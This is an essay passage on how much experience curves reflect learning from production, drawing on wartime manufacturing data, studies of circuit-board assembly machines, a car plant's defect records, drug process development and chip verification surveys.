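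The most doubtful premise is that the builder can measure everything in advance. Suppose a supplier's solvent contains a trace of metal that nobody has measured. If nothing in the drawings, manuals or sensor logs correlates with the metal, then by Yudkowsky's own rule no reasoner, however intelligent, can detect it from them. The 777's frozen door was a similar problem, because engineers can use a computer model to check that a door's parts fit without learning where water will collect. Kokotajlo's food chemist is a better comparison here than his bridge builder. Chip makers can analyse their chemicals before using them, and a designer who expects contamination can order more of these tests. But a broad analysis will find many traces, most of them harmless, and sometimes engineers can learn which ones matter only from damaged chips.

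Yudkowsky's point that people waste evidence does apply here. Once the contaminated chips fail, the failures are evidence of the cause. They may coincide with deliveries of the solvent, or affect only the wafers that passed through one tank. A human team might need months of production to notice the pattern, while a better reasoner might suspect the solvent after a few wafers and confirm it with one chemical test.

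## How much of the fall in cost does production cause?

Some of the fall in cost along an experience curve may have had causes other than learning from production. Both sides of the dispute tend to read the curve as a record of that learning alone. If other causes did contribute, producers learned less from production than the curve suggests, and a better designer has less production experience to replace.

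### A perfect curve with no learning

Falling costs can create an experience curve by themselves, because cheaper products sell better. The economist Matt Clancy gives a hypothetical example in *How useful are learning curves, really?*, an essay on What's New Under the Sun. A solar panel industry in the late 1970s has made 0.4 megawatts of panels so far. Outside research cuts the cost of a panel by 20% every two years, whether or not the industry makes any. Prices fall with costs, and each 20% price cut doubles demand. After the first cut, the industry makes 0.4 megawatts in two years, so its cumulative production doubles to 0.8. After the next cut, it makes 0.8 megawatts, and cumulative production doubles again, to 1.6.

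Plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales, this industry's costs form a perfectly straight line with a learning rate of 20%, even though nobody has learned anything from making panels. If a government ordered a million extra panels to lower costs, costs would not fall as a result.

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warned that economists had put experience curves into models of energy and climate policy without widely appreciating such problems. In his own model, costs fall partly because of production and partly for other reasons. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, write it as two equations, one for unit cost c and one for yearly output Q:

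c = c₀ · Z^(−b) · e^(−a·t)

Q = D₀ · c^(−ε) · e^(d·t)

Z is cumulative production, so b measures the effect of production on cost. Cost also falls at a rate a per year regardless of production. Output equals demand, which grows at a rate d per year at constant prices and rises by about ε% for every 1% fall in price.

Suppose output grows steadily, so that cumulative production grows at the same rate. The yearly fall in cost is then a plus b times that growth, while the growth is d plus ε times the fall in cost. Solving for both and dividing one by the other gives the exponent that an economist would read off the curve:

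apparent b = (a + b·d) / (d + a·ε)

This expression equals the true b if a is zero. In Clancy's example, b and d are zero instead, so it equals 1/ε. If demand doubles when the price falls by 20%, ε is about 3.1, so 1/ε is about 0.32, the exponent that Wright found for airframes.

The curve is just as misleading when production and outside progress both cut cost. Suppose each doubling of cumulative production by itself cuts cost by 7% (b = 0.1), outside progress cuts it by 5% a year, demand grows by 5% a year, and ε is 2. The apparent exponent is then 0.37, a learning rate of 22%. An economist who attributed the whole fall in cost to production would overestimate its effect about threefold.

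The problem also affects products whose buyers ignore the price. When ε is zero, the apparent exponent is b + a/d, so the same yearly progress looks like faster learning in an industry that grows more slowly. Among the 51 products that Lafond and colleagues studied, the costs of beer and of wind turbines both fell by a little under 4% a year. Yet beer has a learning rate of 15% and wind turbines only 5%, because cumulative production of beer took more than twice as long to double. Brewers may have learned more from each doubling, but the same figures would appear if neither industry learned anything from production and both simply got cheaper every year.

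### Why adding time rarely helps

A regression that includes both cumulative production and time can distinguish their effects on cost only to the extent that the two move separately, and in most industries they hardly do. Output tends to grow by a roughly constant percentage a year. Even when output fluctuates, cumulative production grows steadily, because one good or bad year makes little difference to the total.

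Lafond and colleagues worked out how much smoother cumulative production is. If output grows at an average rate g and its yearly growth varies with a standard deviation σ, then the growth of cumulative production varies with a standard deviation of only about

σ · √tanh(g/2)

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which for small numbers is nearly the number itself. For output that grows 10% a year, give or take 10 percentage points, the formula gives a variation of about 2 points. In the actual data for primary aluminium, the growth of yearly output had a standard deviation of 26 points and the growth of cumulative production one of 4. So on a logarithmic scale, experience looks much like a straight line against the calendar.

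They then tested whether experience predicts costs any better than the date does. For each product they took a window of six years, fitted both Wright's law and a constant yearly decline, and forecast the costs that followed. They also gave Wright's law the true figures for later production, which no real forecaster would have. Even with this help it did only slightly better. When one method missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction by about as much. Their two forecasts for solar panels up to 2024, which What's New Under the Sun reproduces, are nearly identical. (An earlier forecasting study by Alberth found experience vastly superior to time, but the larger comparisons by Nagy and by Lafond don't bear this out.)

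Regressions on such data give unreliable estimates. When Nordhaus added a time trend to curves for individual products, some of the estimated effects of experience changed more than tenfold. The economist Peter Thompson simulated costs that depended only on time and random disturbances, yet regressions on the simulated data showed an effect of experience.

Production may still lower costs, but we can hardly ever tell the two explanations apart from an ordinary experience curve, however straight. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report Funk and Magee's finding that some technologies improved substantially before anyone produced them commercially, so commercial production isn't always necessary for improvement. The developers presumably still made and measured laboratory samples, so these cases don't show that thought alone is enough.

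### The Second World War as an experiment

The ideal experiment would be to pick products at random, force their makers to produce far more, and later force them to produce less. The American government did something similar between 1940 and 1945. The army grew from 189,839 men in September 1939 to more than 1.4 million by the attack on Pearl Harbor, and defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942.

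Falling prices were mostly not the reason the government ordered weapons. Price was one of the 1940 criteria for placing contracts, but it was not among the three listed in a statement of March 1942, which began with speed of delivery. A War Department review board wrote in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". These priorities largely remove the feedback from price to demand.

Output also rose, levelled off and fell within a few years, so experience did not grow steadily with time. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943 and reached 400 a month by September. Output fell sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered, but the labour hours per car kept falling more or less continuously. The hours form a fairly straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales. If they had depended on the current rate of output, they should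 have gone back up in 1944.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three datasets. The first contains monthly labour hours per unit for 152 products or plants, of which 124 are aircraft, 23 are Ford products (mostly vehicles) and five are types of ship. The second contains the unit costs of 523 military products, from bombs to clothing, at two dates each. Greenwald found these costs in a formerly classified handbook in the National Archives. The third contains price indices for the contracts of the War Department and its branches.

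For hours and prices, the researchers compared each month's change with that month's growth in cumulative production. They attributed any decline that occurred every month, regardless of how fast cumulative production grew, to the time trend, and the rest to experience. They had unit costs for only two dates per product, so for those they had to rely on differences between products whose output grew at different speeds. The table shows their exponents as learning rates, with and without the time trend, along with the shares of the decline that What's New Under the Sun attributes to experience.

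| Data | Learning rate, experience only | Learning rate, with time trend | Share credited to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

The shares agree with those in the 2020 paper, where the time trend accounts for 33.3%, 60.4% and 54.3% of the decline. The published version, *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), also concludes that experience and outside progress mattered "in roughly similar proportions". Once the regressions included both, the current rate of output had little effect, so economies of scale don't seem to explain the result.

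Labour hours fell by 6.6% a month on average and the other two measures by only 0.8%. One reason is that the labour-hours data come overwhelmingly from aircraft, which improved unusually fast. Another may be that manufacturers bought more machines, which save labour but cost money. Total cost matters more for estimating how cheaply a factory could make robots, and the effect of experience on total cost is much smaller than Wright's 20%.

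### How firm the wartime estimates are

The military gave some weight to price. It may have favoured the cheaper of two types of airplane that could do the same job, and an efficient supplier could hope for further orders. But factories were running near full capacity, and the government had little freedom to pick only the best firms. The contracts also weakened the motive to learn. The government renegotiated most large ones afterwards based on actual costs, so manufacturers often couldn't keep what they saved. Firms might have learned faster with stronger incentives.

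The estimates also depend on how much American industry had produced before the war. Aircraft makers built 62,401 airplanes before the war and 296,429 during it, so for the unit costs the researchers assumed that the makers of each model started with experience equal to about a fifth of its wartime output. This assumption is crude for a bomber with a new design. In their *Online Appendix for "Can stimulating demand drive costs down?"* (2021), Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer vary the amount of prior experience. If it had been only a twentieth of their estimates, the time trend would explain the entire fall in contract prices. They think it very unlikely that their estimates are all wrong by more than a factor of five.

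Other checks in the appendix raise more doubt about the result for contract prices. The main regression assumes that outside progress was equally fast in every branch of the War Department. When the researchers allowed each branch its own trend, the effect of experience disappeared, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the original figure. They had already excluded the Quartermaster branch because it bought goods, such as clothing, that American firms had made in huge quantities for decades. But this was also the branch that fitted the pattern worst, as its prices rose during the war.

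Allowing for separate trends barely changes the result for labour hours, but the result is more sensitive to timing. When the researchers used the previous month's experience instead of the current month's, the estimated effect halved and the time trend grew. When they allowed for unexplained variation carrying over from one month to the next, the time trend changed sign, implying that hours would have risen without experience. The first check suggests that experience mattered less and the second that it mattered more, so the figure of 67% is much less exact than it looks.

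More production very probably reduced the labour needed to build wartime aircraft and vehicles. The evidence that it reduced total cost is weaker, though the 523 unit costs support it. A reasonable guess is that production caused about half of the fall in cost across the wartime economy, but the effect varied so much between products that this would be a poor guess for any one of them.

The label "outside progress" can also mislead, because the time trend may include learning from production. Suppose a plant completes one feedback cycle a month, whether it makes ten airplanes or three hundred. If each cycle yields a similar saving, the plant is learning entirely from production, but the savings appear in the regression as an effect of time. The time trend would also include anything a plant learned from factories that made other products. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer looked for this by adding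 the total output of the war economy to their regressions, but the results differed across the three data sets.

### Machines, pressure and research

Studies of single industries have tried to find out what actually lowered costs as experience grew.

Wartime data cover 2,458 Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel built in American shipyards. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to what the yards and their workers had learned. Thompson later collected better figures on the yards' investment in equipment. According to Lafond and colleagues, he found that earlier writers had greatly overestimated the effect of learning, and that hours had fallen mostly because the yards had more capital per worker.

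Thompson's result favours foresight, because a yard can buy a crane before it has built a ship. But managers may have had to build some ships before they could see where a crane would save the most work, and a regression that attributes the saving to investment wouldn't show this. A finding by Searle, who published the shipbuilding data in 1945, supports foresight more directly. The speed of cost reduction differed more between yards than between types of ship within a yard, so some yards evidently learned more from each ship than others. If human managers differed that much, the number of ships a yard needed to build to reach a given cost depended partly on its managers.

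Better equipment may also explain some of the progress that is attributed to time in regressions. When Bahk and Gort controlled for the age of machinery in individual plants, the effect of calendar time vanished or reversed, which suggests that the industry's general progress reached each plant through newer machines. The makers of those machines may have learned how to design and build them by building earlier ones.

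Mishina's study of the B-17 goes against the wartime averages. He could also account for the amount of equipment, and he rejected cumulative production as the cause of Boeing's gains because productivity stopped improving once output fell. Lafond and colleagues say that his finding doesn't hold generally across their 152 series, and Ford's armoured car is a clear counterexample. Mishina thought the Seattle plant learned when it had to produce faster than it ever had before. Consistent with this, wartime plants that were already working their machines and people hard made especially large productivity gains when orders surged.

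If pressure causes the gains, many of the improvements were probably available earlier, but managers had no urgent reason to look for them. A better planner could look for them before the orders arrived. Other improvements might depend on the higher output itself. Managers of a plant that finishes one bomber a day may never discover that its paint shop can handle only ten a day.

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) examined a large producer of specialty chemicals, product by product. Cost followed experience most closely for products on which the company had run research projects to improve the process. They argued that experience mattered because a company that has sold a lot of a chemical expects to sell a lot more, so it is willing to pay for research that makes it cheaper. For example, a hypothetical project that costs $100,000 and saves 10 cents a kilogram pays for itself only after a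 million kilograms. A company that expects to sell a tenth of that won't start the project, even if its chemists already know what to try.

On this explanation, production causes costs to fall, so a government that ordered more of the chemical would get it more cheaply, even if the chemists learned nothing from the extra batches. AI that made research very cheap could run the same project before the first commercial batch, for thousands of products that don't justify a human team today. This is one of the best reasons to expect foresight to flatten experience curves, and the AI wouldn't need to be cleverer than the company's chemists.

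Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik reached a similar conclusion about solar modules in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (2018). They built a formula for the cost of a module from quantities such as its efficiency, the silicon it uses, the price of silicon and the size of the factory, instead of regressing cost on experience. They then calculated how much each change contributed to the fall in cost between 1980 and 2012. Higher efficiency accounted for almost a quarter of it. They also sorted the changes by underlying cause, and found that learning by doing mattered less than public and private research, the most important cause, and less than larger factories, which were nearly as important as research after 2001.

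Sorting the causes requires judgement, because the same people often do research and improve the production line at the same time. Investors built the larger factories because they expected to sell the output, and governments had subsidised much of the demand. Solar modules therefore needed a growing market to become cheap, even if their makers learned fairly little from making them.

### What remains for foresight to replace

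Suppose production causes half of the decline in a product's cost, and the product has a 20% learning rate. If nothing else improves, each doubling of cumulative production then cuts cost by only about 11%. Cumulative production would have to grow more than seventyfold to halve the cost, compared with ninefold if the curve is taken at face value. A plan to make robots cheap simply by making many of them is therefore likely to fall short unless research and supplier improvements speed up as well.

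This weakens the claim that factories learn only by producing, since a large part of the usual fall in cost may not depend on how many units the factory has made. Better designers could work on that part directly. The rest may also be within their reach, because the wartime regressions don't show whether Ford's engineers needed 3,773 armoured cars to find their savings or whether better engineers would have found them after fifty.

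But thought alone couldn't have achieved all of the fall in cost that production didn't cause. These regressions count only production of the same product, and research can draw on production of other products. Solar researchers could use what chip makers already knew about silicon, which chip makers had learned partly in their own factories. Research can also draw on earlier production of the same product. A chemist improving an existing process can start from the plant's records of temperatures, impurities and failed batches. If the plant had never run, the chemist would have to get that information from small experiments or do without it. Some of what the regressions count as research would therefore have been impossible without earlier production, though perhaps much less production would have been enough.

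More data of the same kind won't be enough to determine how much of the fall in cost is caused by production. As What's New Under the Sun recounts, Levitt, List and Syverson followed a car plant through a year in which its technology hardly changed, and defects fell steadily as cumulative production rose. This is good evidence that the plant was learning from the cars it built. But an engineer might have been able to find a badly fitting part before the first car reached the end of the line, depending on the part and what people already knew about it.

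## What factories learn, and whether it could have been known beforehand

Von Hippel and Tyre, two management researchers at MIT, examined each fault in the two circuit-board machines to learn what people could have known beforehand. A rougher version of this analysis is possible for the car plant that Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) studied in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*.

### Two machines and 27 problems

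A large computer manufacturer had built the machines for its own factories, to automate the mounting of chips on circuit boards. First, a dot of solder paste, with the consistency of toothpaste, is put on every spot where a chip connects to the board. Some dots are as small as a full stop. A machine called a solder paste profiler scans the board with a laser and checks the position, amount and shape of each dot. Then a component placer, a robot arm with a camera, sets each chip down so that each metal leg rests on a dot. Finally, an oven melts the solder, which hardens as the board cools.

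By the time of the study, the first profiler had been in service for 18 months and the first placer for two years. Von Hippel and Tyre counted 27 factory problems that were serious enough to repair and had a known cause. Nobody had expected 22 of them. Users or designers had known about the other five before installation but had left them for later. For example, the company wanted the placer to handle every board without extra setup, but the designers couldn't achieve that in time.

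For each surprise, the researchers started from the cause and worked out what information would have let the designers avoid it. Then they asked where that information had been during the design work.

| Where the information was during design | Profiler | Placer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the designers' laboratory, but they didn't use it | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| In the factory, but the designers didn't know it | 2 | 3 | 5 |
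| Nowhere yet, because the machine's users created it later | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Nowhere yet, because other engineers created it later | 1 | 1 | 2 |

### Tape instead of solder

The placer's designers knew it would press chips onto solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in their laboratory because the rules on hazardous materials would have made solder costly to use there. In the factory, chips slid sideways as the arm pressed them down. The dots of paste were small mounds, firm enough to push a chip out of place when its legs landed on the sides of the mounds instead of the tops.

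The physics is elementary. If a leg presses down with force F on a firm, slippery slope at an angle θ to the horizontal, it gets a sideways push of

F · tan θ

At 20 degrees, that is more than a third of F. Whether the chip moves depends on friction and on how easily the paste gives way. The designers couldn't have looked that up in a mechanics textbook, but they could probably have tested it in an afternoon with a few chips and boards, in a factory that already handled solder.

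A more careful designer would probably have caught this problem by listing the ways tape differs from paste and asking which mattered. The other nine problems in this group may have been harder, since von Hippel and Tyre stress that cause and effect were often subtly linked, even when the designers had all the facts. The crucial fact is also always more conspicuous afterwards. Before the chips started sliding, the shape of the paste was one of a great many things the designers knew about the factory, nearly all of them harmless.

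### Yellow boards

The placer positions a chip by using a camera to detect metal patterns on the surface of the board. The camera worked well in the laboratory on sample boards from the factory, all of which happened to be green. In the factory it sometimes failed, and the engineers who came to investigate found that it failed on light yellow boards because it couldn't distinguish the metal from that background.

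People in the factory had always known the boards varied in colour. They hadn't mentioned it because they didn't know the designers would care, and the designers hadn't thought to ask. The same was true of all five problems in this group. The people involved told the researchers that the factory could easily have supplied the information.

Designers who had seen only green boards could not have deduced that some boards were yellow. But a careful designer could have noticed that the camera relied on contrast and that every test had used the same background, and then asked about other colours. Choosing a camera and lighting that worked on any colour would have made the question unnecessary. The placer also couldn't pick up chips with tilted heat sinks, because its designers didn't know that such parts existed. They could have found out by asking the factory for one sample of every part it used.

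Von Hippel and Tyre think this sort of foresight is much harder than it sounds. A circuit board has many properties, such as size, weight, flexibility and resonant frequency, and any of them might conflict with a new machine. Which ones matter depends on the machine's design. The colour of the boards was irrelevant until the engineers decided to use a vision system, and yellow was a problem only with the particular camera and lighting they chose. Engineers often change their minds during development, which changes the facts they need. The factory couldn't have handed over all of these at the start, because nobody yet knew which would matter.

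This is a good argument that you can't get all the facts in one conversation, but I don't think it shows that you can't get them at all.

The designer knows the design at every stage and can check for conflicts again whenever it changes, but this takes a lot of time. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the boards and chips have 50 properties and the machine has 50 features that might conflict with them, which makes 2,500 pairs. An engineer who spends five minutes on each pair needs about five weeks, and has to repeat much of the work after every major design change. Few managers would pay for that to prevent faults that will show up in the factory anyway.

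Von Hippel and Tyre similarly call learning by doing "the default strategy" and expect designers to put more effort into anticipating faults where failure is expensive, as designers of nuclear power plants do. If checking the pairs took a night of computing instead of five weeks of an engineer's time, it would be worth doing for ordinary machines as well. Some questions could still be answered only in the factory, and answering them would take up its staff's time, so the designer would need to choose them well.

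### Changes after installation

Some months after the profiler went into service, engineers working on another part of the process slightly thinned the solder mask, the plastic film that forms the top layer of the board. They wanted to spread flux (a chemical that helps solder stick) more evenly. The profiler's measurements suddenly became unreliable. It located the surface of the board by bouncing a laser beam off it. The thinner film let more of the light through to metal layers inside the board, so the profiler sometimes located one of these layers instead of the surface.

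The profiler's designers couldn't have known that their colleagues would thin the film, but they could have worked out that the profiler needed a film of a certain thickness and told everyone who might change it. The colleagues could have tried a few of the thinner boards in the profiler before switching over. If one team, or one very capable planner, had been responsible for both the film and the profiler, the conflict would have been no harder to foresee than the sliding chips. The factory discovered the conflict through production mainly because two groups of engineers worked separately.

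Most of the later problems came from the machines' users. Whenever the placer started on a new board design, the operators typed coordinates for every chip. They and the designers had assumed that the operators would correct a position by typing new coordinates. But the operators had to make corrections very often, and they found it quicker to use a command several layers down in a menu that moved a chip by a set amount. They asked the designers for a more convenient version.

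Nobody could have looked up this request beforehand, because the operators didn't yet know they would want it. But a few days' trial with real operators and several board designs might well have shown how often positions needed correcting, though that would still be learning from use, only with far fewer boards.

Von Hippel and Tyre compare these cases with the design of the first supersonic airplane. Its engineers didn't know all the stresses it would meet, but they knew the underlying physics wouldn't change while they worked. A designer can't count on that in a factory, where people may change the conditions as they solve their own problems. The researchers conclude that, where users keep learning, "one can never get it right". This seems correct as long as the users are independent of the designer. But the difficulty is in predicting other people, so it would matter less in a factory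 where the designer also controlled the changes.

### What the count can support

A designer who drew every correct conclusion from the information in the laboratory would therefore have avoided at most 10 of the 22 surprises. One who also asked every right question at the factory would have avoided at most 15, leaving at least seven.

It would be a mistake to apply these numbers, as percentages, to factories in general. The 22 surprises come from two machines at one company, and the researchers included only problems whose cause someone had already found. That excludes any fault the engineers still couldn't explain after two years, and such faults are probably harder than average to foresee. Even if the 22 were a random sample of all such surprises, the 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 22 would run from about 27% to 65%.

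The sample also leaves out everything the designers got right. If they foresaw and prevented 200 possible conflicts, none of those appears among the 27. So the count shows the ways good engineers fail, not how much of a machine's behaviour they can predict. It doesn't weight the problems by cost either, so an awkward menu counts the same as a machine that can't detect half its boards.

Still, in the ten cases, the designers had the facts in their own laboratory. This counts against the view that production reveals only facts that nobody could have known beforehand.

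### Interference finding

All 22 surprises came to light in the factory, although its complexity would seem to make faults harder to find there than in a laboratory. Von Hippel and Tyre call the process interference finding, and illustrate it with an example from the architect Christopher Alexander. To make a metal face perfectly level, an engineer inks a steel block that is already level and rubs the face against it. The ink sticks to the high spots, so the engineer can grind them down without having to guess where they are, and then try again.

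Running a new machine in a factory tests every feature of the machine against every condition there, including combinations that nobody would have thought to check. Conflicts produce obvious symptoms, such as the machine stopping, so using the machine is an easy way to find problems that would be hard to foresee.

Finding these problems also takes surprisingly little production. The camera fails on the first yellow board, and running another thousand green ones would teach engineers nothing new about colour. Most of the conflicts that already existed at installation came to light within a month, while the improvements that users thought of came later. Von Hippel and Tyre therefore suggest that each change to a factory should bring rapid learning that soon slows down, and they cite Tyre and Orlikowski's study of another machine, which found this pattern. They also note that it fits Mishina's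 finding that Boeing's wartime gains followed changes in production more closely than the number of bombers built.

If this is right, the variety of conditions a machine runs under matters more than the number of units it processes. A designer could get much of the benefit by running one early machine in the factory for a month, or by bringing the factory's most unusual boards to the laboratory. Rare faults would take longer to find because they require more units, and slow wear would also take time to appear.

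### From symptom to cause

Ink marks exactly where an engineer needs to grind, but a machine's failure is a less precise guide to its cause. The placer's engineer complained that operators would report only that the machine was "not placing right", which could have had hundreds of technical causes.

Tyre and von Hippel (1997), in *The Situated Nature of Adaptive Learning in Organizations*, went back to the same 27 problems to see how the engineers had found the causes. The engineers could understand the problem without seeing it for themselves in only two cases. They had to go to the plant in all but six, and in 40% they moved between plant and laboratory at least three times. They made 61 of these moves, each requiring two or three hours of driving. In 87% of the visits, they went mainly to look at or test something, and discussion with colleagues or users played no significant part.

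One complaint was that the placer was "drifting", with chips landing further and further from their intended positions. After talking to the users by phone, the engineer decided they must be programming the machine wrongly. They assured him they weren't. When he finally went to the plant, he saw at once that two screws on the camera head had come loose. He had assumed they were secure because he had sealed them with thread-locking glue. The users could have checked the screws at any time, but they didn't know the screws mattered, and he hadn't thought to ask about them.

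The profiler also drifted, and another engineer moved between the plant and the laboratory seven times before she traced the problem to a worn coupling. She already knew how to take the machine apart and what wear looked like, but it had not occurred to her that wear was the cause.

In both cases a better diagnostician could have saved a great deal of time. A list of twenty things to check, read out over the phone, might have found the screws on the first day. The coupling would have been harder, because someone had to run tests and open the machine, and some of the instruments were in the laboratory while the machine was in the plant. But the engineer wasn't waiting for more circuit boards. She needed access to the machine, measurements and the right hypothesis, and more production would have supplied none of these by itself. (It did take some running to wear the coupling out in the first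 place.)

### A car plant's first year

The car plant gives a better idea of how such lessons add up. According to an article from Chicago Booth, the business school where Syverson teaches, the carmaker had redesigned the car, rearranged the assembly line, installed new machines and made teams responsible for tasks along the line just before the data begin. The economists used detailed production records to track defects per car, starting with the first week in which the plant made more than 100 cars.

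Within eight weeks, defects per car had fallen by more than 80%. They fell by about another 10% over the rest of the period, presumably 10% of the starting level, because defects plotted against cumulative production formed close to a straight line on logarithmic scales. The early fall was faster partly because a plant with steady output doubles its cumulative production three times between the end of week one and the end of week eight, but fewer than three more times in the rest of the year.

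Each team looked after five consecutive operations and wrote its problems on a whiteboard. About every two weeks, managers came round to decide with the team which problems to fix and how, for example by moving the tools at a workstation or changing the order of the operations. The plant removed most of the defects in eight weeks, which allowed time for only about four rounds of these visits. The plant learned little more about a problem from cars built after a team had written it down and before anyone had fixed it, though those cars count as much as any others in Wright's formula.

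What's New Under the Sun describes two of the lessons. In one case, two neighbouring parts sometimes fitted together badly. Workers and auditors traced this to a moulded plastic part whose shape varied too much from piece to piece, and the plant fixed the problem by slightly changing the plastic's chemical composition.

A designer who knows how much a part varies can predict how often it will fit badly. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the fit is bad when the gap between the two parts is off by more than half a millimetre, and that the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of a quarter of a millimetre. Then about one car in 22 has a bad fit. If a better plastic halves the standard deviation, about one in 16,000 does. Measuring fifty mouldings would give a fair estimate of the standard deviation before anyone had built a car, and finding a better plastic would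 take trials with the mould but not the assembly line.

So this lesson is most like the yellow boards. Whoever ran the mould had the information, or could easily have got it. The main risk is that the first fifty mouldings are more alike than later ones, for example because they all came from one batch of plastic.

In the other case, workers sometimes failed to bolt down an interior part firmly enough. The plant changed their procedure and had other workers check the bolt. Every car designer knows that people sometimes leave bolts loose, so in that sense the information was available, as it was with the tape. It would have been harder to know which bolt would give trouble, because that may depend on how people work at that station when the line runs at full speed. A designer could have ordered an extra check on every bolt in the car, but at considerable expense, whereas the plant learned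 from production where a check was worth the money.

Knowing where to look was valuable because the defects were very concentrated. According to Chicago Booth, the worst fifth of the stations produced 90% of them, on average 36 times as many per station as the rest. The same stations had problems on both of the plant's shifts, although different people worked at them, so the problems came largely from the process itself. Engineers had laid out that process before the first car was built, which makes it more plausible that someone could have predicted the bad stations, though nobody seems to have tested this.

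These two lessons are illustrations, and no one has sorted all of the plant's lessons by who had the information beforehand. They can't be added to the 22 surprises to make a larger sample.

### The second shift

The plant started a second shift seven weeks after the first. Its workers had trained for a week by watching the first shift, and Syverson thinks they were probably less experienced on average, because senior workers tend to choose the first shift. Yet their defect rate on their first full day was identical to the first shift's, according to What's New Under the Sun. Chicago Booth reports that it was lower and that the second shift kept making fewer errors throughout the year.

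If the lessons had been mainly tacit skill, the newcomers should have performed much worse at first, unless they could acquire it in a week of watching. Absences suggest the same, since defects rose only slightly when experienced workers stayed at home. Levitt, List and Syverson conclude that the workers were an important channel for learning but didn't retain most of the knowledge, which had gone into the procedures, the layout and the parts.

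This removes one obstacle to foresight. An engineer could have written a different plastic or an extra check on a bolt into the plans before the plant opened, had they known it was needed. The second shift's success can't show whether anyone could have known beforehand, because the newcomers started well only after the first shift had built thousands of faulty cars, or at least had spent seven weeks finding out what was wrong with them.

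The plant's later models are more discouraging for foresight. The plant added two more cars to the line, several weeks apart, on the same platform as the first and with a similar frame and powertrain. Each began with a very high defect rate, and defects on the existing cars also rose for a while because the plant had to divert effort to the new one. The staff couldn't avoid new problems even though they knew the line, the platform and their own recent mistakes. As with the circuit boards, the facts that mattered seem to have depended on each design.

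A small trial had not been enough for the first model either. For a few weeks before the records begin, the plant had built a small number of prototypes to remove major problems and train the workers. The fall of more than 80% came afterwards, so it consists entirely of defects that the prototypes hadn't revealed or the staff hadn't fixed. A part that fits badly one time in 22 can easily fit well in every one of a handful of cars. But the staff might have caught that fault by measuring the mouldings, and the loose bolt by rehearsing the job at full speed, so the defects may have remained more because of how the staff used the trial than because of the limits of a small trial.

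## Learning in the laboratory and in simulation

The car plant built prototypes for a few weeks, but its staff fixed most of the defects only after production began. Companies in other industries do far more of their learning beforehand, in laboratories or on computers. Whether this works depends largely on how well these trials predict the behavior of the real process, which varies enormously from one technology to another.

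### Drugs from chemistry and drugs from cells

Pisano (1994), in *Knowledge, Integration, and the Locus of Learning*, called this kind of early learning "learning before doing" and looked for its effects in 23 projects to develop manufacturing processes for drugs. Some projects used traditional chemical synthesis, and the others used biotechnology, in which living cells typically make the drug. He compared each project's emphasis on laboratory experiments with the time it took to develop the process. Chemical synthesis projects that emphasised laboratory experiments more were faster, but extra laboratory work didn't seem to save time in biotechnology.

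Pisano's explanation is that chemists had deep theoretical and practical knowledge of their processes, while biotechnology was often more of an art than a science. Theory helps partly because chemists can use it to predict how the factory will differ from the laboratory. For example, a reaction that gives off heat does so throughout the liquid, but the heat escapes through the surface of the vessel. For vessels of the same shape, the surface per litre is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume, so a 10,000-litre reactor has only about a twenty-second as much surface per litre as a one-litre flask. A chemist who knows this can work out from experiments in the flask how slowly to add the ingredients in the factory. In a large vat of cells, it is also harder to remove heat, supply oxygen and mix the contents, and the cells may respond to any of these problems by changing what they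 make.

If the 23 projects were divided about evenly, each group had only about a dozen. In a group that small, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.58 to pass the usual test of significance, so Pisano could easily have missed a moderate benefit in biotechnology. The chemical result could also partly reflect how easy the projects were, since a team with a well-understood reaction can do more in the laboratory and would probably finish early anyway.

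Still, the explanation is plausible, and it implies that a company with little theory to guide it should move its process into the factory early, because it can't learn much of what it needs to know in the laboratory. Pisano returned to the subject in *Learning-before-doing in the development of new process technology* (1996).

Biotechnology has since moved part of the way towards the chemical pattern. Companies that make antibodies now tend to reuse much the same process for each new one and test variations in small automated vessels that imitate the large production vessels. This is easier because antibodies resemble one another and the industry has already made many of them, so its foresight depends partly on earlier production. Treatments made from a patient's own cells are much harder to standardise, because the raw material differs with every patient.

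### Why chips fail when the logic is known

Chip designers have better theory than either kind of drug maker. The logic of a chip follows exact rules that engineers wrote, so a computer can calculate what the chip should do before anyone makes it. One might expect the logic of most new designs to work the first time.

Very few chip designs are right the first time. Siemens EDA, which sells software for designing and checking chips, surveyed 604 people in the industry for its *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026). Of the 320 who worked on chips made to a fixed design, rather than chips that customers can reprogram, only 5% reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first chips made from the design needed no revision before production. Siemens EDA put the figure at 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* quotes Harry Foster, who runs the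 survey, as saying that the rate had historically been around 30% and was 24% in the survey before the 2024 one.

Part of this decline may come from changes in who answered. The survey recruited people from industry lists until 2022 and through a sample provider from 2024 on, according to Siemens EDA's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution*, so the earlier figures aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. This change in recruitment doesn't affect the fall from 14.4% to 5%. If all 320 people answered the question, 5% is 16 of them, and chance alone would give a range of roughly 3% to 8%. But the 2026 survey also had especially many participants who work on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right.

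Inexperience may also have contributed. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* reports that the 2024 decline was especially large among companies that used to buy their chips and now design their own, such as carmakers. Established chip companies presumably knew how to avoid some of the newcomers' mistakes.

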